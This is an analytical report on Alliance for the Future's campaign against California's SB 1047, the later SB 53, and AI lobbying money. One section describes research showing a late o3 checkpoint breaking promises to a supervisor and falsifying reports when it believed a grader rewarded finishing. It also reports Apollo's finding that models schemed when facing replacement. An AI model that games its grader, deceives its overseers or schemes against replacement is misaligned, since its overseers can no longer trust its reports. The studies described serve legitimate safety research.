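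### Newsom's reasons

Newsom gave four main reasons in his veto message, which Mowshowitz reproduced with hostile commentary. The table compares them with what opponents had been saying.

| Newsom's reason | AFTF's position | Larger opponents' position |
|---|---|---|
| The bill covers only the biggest models, so it could give "a false sense of security" about smaller ones | Close to the opposite: the bill would reach too many small developers | a16z also feared for small developers; Lofgren called the thresholds arbitrary |
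| It ignores whether a system is used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions | The law should punish people who misuse AI | The California Chamber of Commerce and Ng wanted a focus on risky applications |
| It does not rest on evidence about how AI systems are developing | The bill's concerns were "baseless" and "non-empirical" | Lofgren saw "little evidentiary basis" |
| It might curtail innovation | Agreed, above all for startups and open source | Nearly all of them agreed |

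Almost everyone shared the last two objections with AFTF, so we can't tell from them who persuaded Newsom. On high-risk uses, his objection most closely matches that of the Chamber of Commerce, which had complained by June that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications." Newsom and AFTF both disliked rules on developers. But Newsom asked whether an AI system handles sensitive data or makes critical decisions, which suggests rules for hospitals, banks and electricity companies, and AFTF had argued against supervising businesses' use of AI in that way.

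Newsom's veto message does not mention open-source models, startups, regulatory capture or the threat of jail, the themes AFTF had pressed hardest. Earlier in September he had warned publicly of the bill's "chilling effect," which Mowshowitz interpreted as concern about small developers. That concern was closer to AFTF's case, but Li, Ng and Y Combinator's founders were making the same case to much larger audiences.

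Newsom also rejected some of AFTF's views. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve." He departed from the positions of the Chamber of Commerce and OpenAI by saying that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, 17 by Chau's count in From the New World.

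Few people on either side believed the first reason was sincere. Mowshowitz pointed out that a bill covering smaller models would have been more likely to be vetoed, and he could find only one commentator, Dean Ball, who thought even some of the message was sincere. His point is persuasive, because if Newsom had wanted a broader bill, he could have told Wiener so at any time in the previous seven months.

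### Why supporters thought they lost

If Newsom's stated reasons were not his real ones, the veto message is a poor guide to who influenced him. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives another explanation, drawn from anonymous supporters of the bill. They thought they had won over the public and the legislature but then lost to Newsom's friends. Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

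Alexander gives most weight to Ron Conway, an investor and one of Newsom's biggest donors, who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway gave $200,000 to his defense and rallied technology executives to support him. Alexander thinks something similar applied to two other wealthy opponents of the bill, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan of Y Combinator. He also reports gossip that Pelosi wanted to deny a victory to Wiener, who might compete with her daughter for her seat in Congress. a16z's campaign got most of the attention on Twitter, but Alexander doubts that it had the most political influence.

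Supporters of a failed bill tend to blame money and connections instead of the bill itself, and the claims about motive are guesswork. But these sources had no reason to protect AFTF. They called a16z's campaign dishonest, and they did not include AFTF among the opponents they held responsible.

Of the possible influences on the veto, Fei-Fei Li's is the best documented. According to Alexander, both the letter from members of Congress and Pelosi's statement prominently cited her Fortune article. On the day of the veto, Newsom named her first among the experts who would help California develop new rules for AI. Alexander adds that a16z had invested in her startup, which was worth more than a billion dollars, and that neither Fortune nor the politicians disclosed this. This doesn't prove that Li changed Newsom's mind, but it shows that he valued her judgment. There is no comparable evidence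 for AFTF.

Chau's own writing supports this. In August he quoted Lofgren at length and listed Pelosi, Li, Ng, Y Combinator and a16z to show how broad the opposition had become. After the veto he again named Pelosi and the House Science Democrats, along with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in Congress, and the open letters from academics and founders. He linked to AFTF's official statement, which praised people for putting aside partisan politics, but he did not say that AFTF had brought about the veto. The powerful opponents AFTF cited do not seem to have cited it in return.

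Those opponents would almost certainly have come forward without AFTF. The trade associations had already done so. Meta and Google had products to defend and their own lobbyists, and a16z and Y Combinator had startups to protect. AFTF may have made some developers angry a few weeks sooner, which could have helped Y Combinator collect signatures in June, but no one has shown a connection. Newsom would very likely have vetoed the bill even if AFTF had never existed.

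The wider e/acc movement has a somewhat better claim to have helped bring about the veto. Tan had taken up its cause in 2023, and Marc Andreessen had turned much of its doctrine into a manifesto. Both men ran large organizations that fought the bill. They were also investors with obvious financial reasons to oppose it, so it is hard to say how much e/acc ideas mattered.

### From the veto to SB 53

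California enacted a law on the largest AI models exactly one year after the veto. Newsom had asked Li to work on new rules with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to test models, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of dangerous incidents. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

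| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must publish a redacted copy | Must publish one |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
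| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers | Included | Included |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No such ban |
| Largest fine for a first safety violation | 10% of the model's computing cost | $1 million |

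Wiener therefore recovered most of the transparency rules but gave up those that would have let the state hold a developer to a standard of care. The fines give some idea of how much lighter the new law is. SB 1047 would have capped the fine for a first violation at about $10 million for the cheapest model it covered, ten times the limit in SB 53.

SB 53 casts further doubt on Newsom's first reason for the veto. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, but he signed a law with the same computing threshold and put its heaviest duties on an even smaller group of companies. The provisions that SB 53 left out were ones developers had fought, including the shutdown requirement and the duty to prevent harm by other people using their models. AFTF had wanted those gone too. It had also wanted California to leave AI research alone, but it lost on that point,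 because the leading developers have had to publish their safety plans and follow them since January 2026.

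## What did it say about AI safety organizations, and was it fair?

AFTF made four main charges against AI safety organizations: billionaires with an agenda funded them, they were extremists, their proposals served the largest AI companies, and they rigged their research. AFTF was mostly right about the funding, though its favorite detail was out of date. The charge about large companies fits some proposals from 2023 but fits SB 1047 poorly. Calling the research "rigged" was unfair, although some experiments had real weaknesses.

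| Subject | AFTF's words | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Money | "SBF-funded" | Mid-2024 |
| Money | "Doomer billionaires" | August 2024 |
| Motive | "an extremist organization" | Mid-2024 |
| Big companies | SB 1047 would "permanently entrench large AI companies over startups" | Mid-2024 |
| Big companies | Companies "seeking to engage in regulatory capture" | March 2025 |
| Evidence | "rigged experiments" | March 2025 |

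The 2024 phrases come from essays Chau published in his newsletter, From the New World, while he ran Alliance for the Future. The 2025 phrases come from the group's submission to the White House.

### Who paid for the Center for AI Safety

Chau's main target was the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. "SBF" is Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his money did reach CAIS. In October 2023, lawyers for the bankrupt exchange told a court that FTX had paid CAIS $6.5 million between May and September 2022.

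FTX collapsed that November, 15 months before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. By the time Chau wrote, Bankman-Fried was in prison and had no money to give. "SBF-funded" was true of the center's first year, but it suggested that he was still funding support for the bill.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was a more relevant donor. It gave CAIS $5.2 million in late 2022, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), and made further grants the next year. Chau's August complaint in From the New World about billionaires "paying the salaries" of CAIS was therefore fair as a claim about CAIS's funding. But the formal sponsor of SB 1047 was CAIS's separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and the 2022 funding for the charity doesn't show who paid for work on the bill.

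Open Philanthropy's grants to other organizations were often much larger. Politico's figures include these:

| Recipient | What it is | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million for its 2019 launch; $42 million in 2021 |
| OpenAI | AI developer | $30 million in 2017 |
| RAND | Think tank | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity in 2023 |
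| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy nonprofit | $5.2 million in 2022 |
| Horizon fellowship | Program that places technology specialists in Congress, agencies and think tanks | Nearly $3 million in 2022 |

By October 2023 the grantmaker had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, according to Matsakis, so the 2022 grant to CAIS was less than 2% of the total. AFTF could have made a stronger case about donors by writing less about Bankman-Fried and more about Georgetown and RAND.

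One episode at RAND bears out the worry about quiet influence. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and effective altruist, emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked this only because the plan was unfinished, and that funders had no say in its recommendations.

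Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that many of its AI policy grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. His statement was hard to reconcile with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said it valued ideological diversity, however.

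David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure" of who backs such fellows. That standard is reasonable, but AFTF would have trouble meeting it. As a 501(c)(4), AFTF is allowed to keep its donors private, even while it criticizes other groups over theirs.

Safety advocates have more money now than when Chau complained. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that these advocates' political committees had become a major source of election funding by October 2026.

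### Who wrote SB 1047, and what did they believe?

Within days of the veto, Alliance for the Future (AFTF) told its readers that CAIS had "written and co-sponsored" SB 1047. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and an outside group that promotes it is a sponsor. The bill had three sponsors, and AFTF named only CAIS.

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that much of the bill's detail came from its sponsors. He assumed CAIS had supplied technical expertise. Encode Justice, a youth group, brought a network of about a thousand young activists. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit with no roots in EA, contributed CalCompute, the plan for a public computing cluster. Wiener had also been attending gatherings in San Francisco where researchers and entrepreneurs discussed AI. CAIS did help write the bill, but AFTF left out the parts of this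 history that didn't fit a story about EA donors.

Chau also wrote that CAIS "believes AI research is likely to lead to human extinction." Hendrycks, speaking for himself, has said something close to this. In a 2023 comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, he put his probability of doom above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. In surveys, a typical AI researcher gives about 5%.

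But CAIS as an organization had taken a milder position. The statement on extinction it organized in May 2023 called for treating the risk as a global priority and gave no probability. A person can sign such a statement while thinking extinction quite unlikely, just as people who don't expect a nuclear war still want to prevent one.

"Extremist" also suggests extreme methods, but CAIS was publishing research and lobbying for a bill, much as AFTF was lobbying against it. Chau went further in August, when he wrote that the billionaires behind CAIS "believe, verbatim, in 'human extinction'." That wording could mean either that they fear extinction or that they favor it. He also accused them of "dirty tricks", though his main example was a change to the bill that he thought came too late.

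Critics had better grounds for questioning Hendrycks's business interests. He co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing, and SB 1047 would have increased demand for testing. Opponents pointed out this conflict of interest, which was real, although Alexander calls them trolls. He reports that Hendrycks then dealt with it by giving away about $20 million in AI company equity.

### Did the largest AI companies want these rules?

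OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, endorsed it, and Anthropic came to support it. Alexander thought this proved the charge of regulatory capture "exactly wrong," and complained that no opponent seemed to have withdrawn the accusation.

He was right that the bill was not a plot by the leading companies, but Chau's claim that it would entrench large companies was about its effects and did not require a plot. Economists have long noted that sincere campaigners and self-interested firms can push for the same rule without coordinating. The problem with Chau's claim is that the firms he expected to benefit hired lobbyists to stop the bill, and they presumably understood their own interests.

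The charge fits 2023 better. Altman had urged Congress to require licenses for advanced AI, and Alstott and several other experts with Open Philanthropy funding wanted the same. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing, saying it looked like "picking winners."

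Others besides AFTF objected. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told Politico that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. Neither was an accelerationist, and both wanted more regulation of the harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy.

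Levine answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models impose costs on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not on smaller developers. Moskovitz said he would give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Levine's argument does not hold for a startup trying to catch up with the leaders, which would have to meet the same requirements with less money. AFTF's 2025 submission mentions neither the exemption for small developers nor the big companies' opposition to SB 1047.

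### Is AI progress slowing down?

AFTF also attacked safety groups' predictions. Chau argued in a From the New World paper on runaway self-improvement that AI progress is continuous and slowly diminishing. The paper probably dates from mid-2024, and AFTF lists it as its own research. In it, Chau accused people who expect a runaway of "AI monotheism," the belief that AI is exempt from a rule that governs every other field. The "soft" version of this belief holds that AI gives human researchers unusually powerful tools, and the "hard" version holds that AI will do the research itself.

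He conceded that a field's ability to improve itself might grow exponentially, but said the returns shrink even faster. To explain why progress would look gradual, he quoted the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose tasks differ enormously in how much computing power they need (counting both better hardware and better software), so that the logarithm of the power needed follows a bell curve. The share of tasks that computers can do is then

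share = Φ((log C − μ) / σ)

where C is the power available, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the power needed, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If C grows exponentially, log C rises in a straight line, and computers work their way steadily across the curve. In the illustration below, C grows tenfold every two years and one standard deviation is a hundredfold difference.

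| Year | Power available, relative to what the median task needs | Share of tasks computers can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/10,000 | 2% |
| 4 | 1/100 | 16% |
| 8 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 100 | 84% |
| 16 | 10,000 | 98% |

No single year brings a leap, even though computing power grows 100-million-fold. But Hanson's model assumes that C grows at a fixed rate, and the result depends on this. People who worry about self-improvement think AI will raise that rate, so the model can't settle the dispute. If AI doubled the rate from year 8, the move from 50% to 84% would take two years instead of four.

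Measurements are more useful. Since March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tracked their "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold growth a year. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The time horizons of the best public models had grown from about one hour to as many as 27 hours.

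Chau was right that progress would be continuous, since the horizons have climbed along a fairly smooth curve, but they have shown no sign of diminishing. He could object that companies spend far more on AI than they did in 2024, so each dollar or hour of research might still be producing less progress. That is possible, but his paper's title refers to progress itself, which has sped up.

The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tasks with checkable answers also make the models look more capable than they are. When METR asked models to design new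 AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) sees a still wider gap between tests and real work. He compared projections from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI saw and 41 times what Google saw, and the gap was growing. His comparison supports Chau's doubt that AI could soon direct its own research. The length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI still rose between June and October, though much less than projected, so the comparison doesn't show that progress is slowing.

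The most direct evidence on self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and it saw no strong diminishing returns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from this that full self-improvement might be less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

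Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, drew a more careful lesson. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps:

1. Better models do more and better research work.
2. That work adds to total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back.
3. More research effort produces better models.

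Davidson thought the evidence for the first step was now much stronger than he had expected. On the second, speed had doubled without a matching jump in computing power, which ruled out the strictest bottlenecks, though others could appear later. The third looked slightly stronger, partly because reinforcement learning had made progress easier. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and shifts towards whatever an automated grader scores well. He still thought a runaway loop "could go either way."

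AFTF had noticed reinforcement learning early. In September 2024 it wrote that OpenAI's o1, a model built with that method, made "clear improvements in math, coding, and knowledge questions." It did not connect these improvements to its claim that progress was diminishing.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls full self-improvement possible but not inevitable. Chau may be right about the outcome, but his probability of "far less than 0.01%" looks much too confident when specialists with access to better evidence can't rule the outcome in or out. To his credit, he ended the paper by telling readers to defer to "current and future empirical evidence" over his model.

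### Did safety researchers rig their experiments?

In its 2025 submission, AFTF told the White House that a "tiny group" of safety researchers was publishing papers that "largely consist of rigged experiments intended to produce the desired result." It named none of the papers. The charge is fair only if the experiments were designed so that no other result was possible.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), a well-documented study by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, allows such a test. It examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developers intend or only to score well with the grader. Usually nobody can tell, because the grader rewards what the developers intend and both kinds of model behave alike.

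The researchers separated the two as follows:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who demanded honesty. Another set reversed the roles.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set. The documents described what the grader and the leaders preferred but never how AI models behaved, so that the copies would have no behavior to imitate.
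3. They gave both copies the same programming job. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its word and completing the job.
4. They counted how often each copy broke its promise.

They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in its reinforcement learning.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
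|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second scenario, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

Critics can reasonably call the setup artificial. The researchers planted false beliefs and staged a dilemma, so 87% is not the rate at which o3 breaks promises in ordinary use. They also used versions without safety training that OpenAI did not release. But both copies faced the same dilemma, so the dilemma alone cannot explain the gap between them. The late version also broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the researchers did not have to teach it to be dishonest.

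A better criticism is that they revised the training recipe and documents extensively, which they say was necessary to get reliable results. People who keep adjusting a method can unintentionally end up with the answer they expected. In an early attempt, they described only one party's preferences at a time, and the models' behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever party it was.

The researchers guarded against this in several ways. They also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, across 14 sets of tasks. The grader's influence grew during o3's training, while the results of contests between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. They also tried the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one coding preference, the average shift towards the grader rose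 from 33 to 86 percentage points for an OpenAI open-weight model, but only from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

In one check, the researchers trained a model to please users and expected the method to detect this, but the model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attributed this to how they had trained the model, which had started out favoring the grader. Their explanation is plausible but not conclusive. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training is also limited to a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks.

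These are reasons to treat the size of the effect with caution, but they do not mean the study was rigged. The method sometimes found little or no effect. The early version of o3 showed only a small gap, and the ordinary Kimi K2.5 showed none when the researchers set the grader against users on that coding preference. AFTF suspects AI companies of using safety fears against their rivals, so it might point out that OpenAI helped run the study, but the unflattering finding was about OpenAI's own model.

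AFTF's complaint was stronger against some of the work available when it wrote. In a December 2024 study of scheming, Apollo often instructed models to pursue a goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers planned to replace them. Misbehavior is less surprising after an instruction like that. But Apollo published the instructions and reported that a few models schemed without them. AFTF could have argued that the scenarios were contrived and the headlines overblown. Instead, it accused the researchers of fixing their results, without offering evidence that they had been dishonest.

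### From "doomers" to "human centered acceleration"

By 2026 AFTF's opponents included groups from outside the AI safety movement. That March, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) called for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers included the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, both from the safety movement, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded a Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 50 organizations. With its slogan, "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition," safety advocates were now accusing their opponents of serving big companies.

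The label "doomer billionaires" doesn't fit a teachers' union or a group of pastors, and some of these organizations appeal to the same conservatives AFTF was courting. AFTF hasn't explained its change of tone, but the new opposition and the change of writers from Chau to Siefring are likely reasons.

| | 2024 | 2025 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of AI | "unscientific Doomer billionaires" | "fear-mongers" | People whose questions "are not fringe anxieties" |
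| Their worries | "baseless, non-empirical concerns" | "unfounded worst-case fears" | Concerns that "deserve to be taken seriously" |
| What the law should do | Punish "bad actors," not AI research | Focus on "abuses of AI" | Protect people "from misuses as they arise" |

The last column combines an essay by Siefring with Alliance for the Future's statement of principles on "human centered acceleration." The first two rows show a real but incomplete change, since AFTF was still dismissing "speculative or imaginary" harms when it praised President Trump's AI framework. Siefring was also answering a somewhat different worry, since Chau's insults were about extinction, which Siefring did not mention.

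The position in the last row has hardly changed. AFTF's principles apply "guardrails" to misuses "as they arise," through "iterative fixes." That is still a policy of responding to harm after it happens, as Chau had wanted in 2024. It would not have satisfied the sponsors of SB 1047, who wanted developers to test for catastrophic dangers before releasing a model.

Siefring came closer to a new position when he wrote that powerful systems "require clear rules, accountability, and transparency." AFTF had told the White House a year earlier that the law should target only abuse, whereas a transparency rule can apply to a developer before anyone has misused its model. But Siefring did not say what developers should have to disclose, or to whom, and he then immediately warned that "precaution cannot become paralysis."

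## How do its money and reach compare with larger industry groups?

Alliance for the Future is tiny beside the other groups that want lighter AI rules. It publishes no budget and names no donors, but the public signs all suggest a small operation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with broadly the same aims, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. But it had achieved little with its money by the end of the 2026 midterm elections, so the two may differ less in influence than in money.

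### AFTF's own finances

Alliance for the Future lists five current people on its team page, none of them junior staff. At least four have other work, so the group may not employ anyone full time.

The clearest sign of AFTF's spending is a lobbying contract. Hilltop Advocacy, a California consulting firm, registered as its federal lobbyist effective February 17, 2025. A firm generally has to register once it expects to earn more than $3,500 from a client in a quarter, which suggests that AFTF was paying at a rate of at least $14,000 a year. The registration lists no fee, so the rate may have been much higher. The firm's contact person, Erin Siefring, shares a surname with AFTF's senior fellow, Neil Siefring. If the two are connected, the contract and the fellowship may be a single arrangement rather than separate signs of growth.

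The contract began more than four months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so it doesn't cover AFTF's spending on that campaign. Under California's own disclosure rules, an organization that hires no lobbyist must still report to the state if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence legislation, which can include urging the public to contact legislators. It is unclear whether AFTF spent that much in any quarter of 2024.

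Tax returns would be more informative. A 501(c)(4) must file a return with the Internal Revenue Service every year and show it to anyone who asks. The full version, Form 990, lists total income, total spending, and the pay of directors and senior staff. A group that normally takes in $50,000 or less can instead file a short electronic notice with almost no financial information.

A web search for AFTF's return finds only other organizations' returns. This doesn't show that AFTF failed to file, or that it is small enough to use the postcard. ProPublica's database, the best-known free source of returns, omits postcard filers, according to a standard note on pages such as *Alliance For Safety And Justice Action Fund*.

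Even a full tax return would not identify AFTF's donors. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has not had to name its large donors to the IRS, though it must keep a record of them. The public would normally learn a name only if AFTF or the donor chose to reveal it, or if someone gave money specifically for election advertising. AFTF could therefore have a rich backer unknown to the public. Its visible work gives little sign of one, since publishing papers, signing coalition letters and paying one lobbying firm are fairly cheap.

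### The larger groups on both sides

In 2024 IBM and Meta led a loose campaign against strict rules for advanced AI, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm a16z and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Trade associations also joined. Bloomberg Government lists OpenAI and Apple among the partner companies of Chamber of Progress, which counted AFTF as an ally against SB 1047.

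In 2025, Marc Andreessen and his a16z co-founder Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the super PAC network Leading the Future, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

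| Group | What it is | Known scale | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTF | 501(c)(4) | Five people listed; one outside lobbying firm; no published budget | 2025–26 |
| Meta and Nvidia | Companies with their own lobbyists | About $24 million for Meta and $640,000 for Nvidia, on all federal issues | 2024 |
| Chamber of Progress | Trade association | Partners include OpenAI and Apple | 2025 |
| Abundance Institute | Think tank | Has its own head of AI policy, Neil Chilson | 2024 |
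| Leading the Future | Super PAC network | Over $100 million at launch; just over $20 million left after the midterms | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) tied to Leading the Future | $10 million advertising campaign | From November 2025 |
| Meta's super PACs | Committees for state elections | About $65 million planned | 2026 |
| Public First | Super PAC network that favors regulation | About $15 million on one House primary | 2026 |
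| Alliance for a Better Future | Nonprofit that favors safeguards | One lobbying filing, with no spending reported | 2026 |

The figures measure different things. Meta's $24 million covered all its lobbying, including on privacy and children's safety. A super PAC's launch total can include money that donors have pledged but not yet given. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for tighter financial regulation, counted $75.1 million that Leading the Future had actually raised by an earlier point in the election cycle.

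Donors give to Leading the Future, which passes money to affiliates that buy the advertisements. By the same count, its Republican arm, American Mission, had raised only $250,000 on its own but had received $10 million from within the network and spent about that much on elections. Another affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats. A voter who sees an American Mission advertisement would need to look up two committees to learn that the money came from technology investors.

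The "well-funded opposition" Chau warned about used to pay mainly for research and policy staff, but it has since moved into elections. Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter that group. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

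By late June 2026, groups in favor of regulation had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million by groups against it, according to a tally that Transformer compiled from federal filings (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The tally leaves out lobbying, where companies have a large advantage, so it does not show that safety advocates had more money overall.

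Other groups that favor safeguards include Guardrails Alliance and Alliance for a Better Future, a Virginia nonprofit whose name is easy to confuse with AFTF's. Alliance for a Better Future hired the lobbying firm ACG Advocacy in February 2026. congress.wiki lists children's online safety, privacy and intellectual property among the nonprofit's lobbying issues. Like AFTF, it has an outside lobbying firm and no published budget.

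### What each kind of spending buys

A lobbyist's fee mainly buys time with the people who write laws, and many lobbyists now work on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted 3,570 people who reported lobbying on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, according to Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics. The total had risen 168% since 2022, which implies about 1,300 that year. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate power and used a broad definition, but AFTF could not come close to matching even half that number.

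Some of this access comes through travel. Sludge (2026) found that the Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit full of lobbyists for companies such as OpenAI and a16z, paid for congressional staff to visit San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. Senior aides toured Meta, Amazon and the defense contractors Palantir and Anduril. AFTF's nearest equivalent was Chau's series of AI Bloomers gatherings in Washington.

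Access to lawmakers seems to have mattered in 2024. Ted Lieu, the Democratic congressman whom a safety advocate had lobbied at a film screening, had once said AI left him "freaked out." By that spring he was co-chair of the House's AI task force and unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on advanced models. The task force's Republican chairman, Jay Obernolte, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. Obernolte has a degree in AI and may well have opposed licensing anyway, and Lieu had already expressed doubts in 2023. AFTF was only weeks old, so it deserves very little credit for the change.

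Issue advertising tries to influence voters. Build American AI's $10 million campaign promotes a national AI policy without asking anyone to vote for or against a candidate, so a 501(c)(4) can pay for it. The budget comes to about six cents for each person who voted in the 2024 presidential election. An advertiser with that budget has to choose a few places, such as the area around the Capitol, or a narrow audience.

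A super PAC can threaten a politician's career, which lobbyists and issue advertisements cannot do. The threat is also cheap if it works, because it influences politicians the group never attacks. If a network spent $8 million to defeat one candidate who supports regulation, and all 535 members of Congress took notice, the warning would cost about $15,000 per member. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that these campaigns are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians."

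Crypto companies had shown that this could succeed. Their super PAC, Fairshake, which a16z also helped fund, spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter in California, and both lost. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) describes Leading the Future as an attempt to repeat this with AI.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

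Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main target. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to California's SB 53. He was running for the open congressional seat in Manhattan's 12th District, where the Democratic primary effectively decided the winner.

Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million trying to defeat Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Rogelberg puts his supporters' spending at $19 million because she includes other groups that favor AI safety. Sledge puts the two main networks' combined spending on his race at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries that year.

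The network's advertisements did not have to mention AI. One attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration authorities use. That charge was likely to hurt him among Manhattan Democrats. Such an attack can work even if voters have never heard of the RAISE Act, as long as other politicians understand why the network paid for it.

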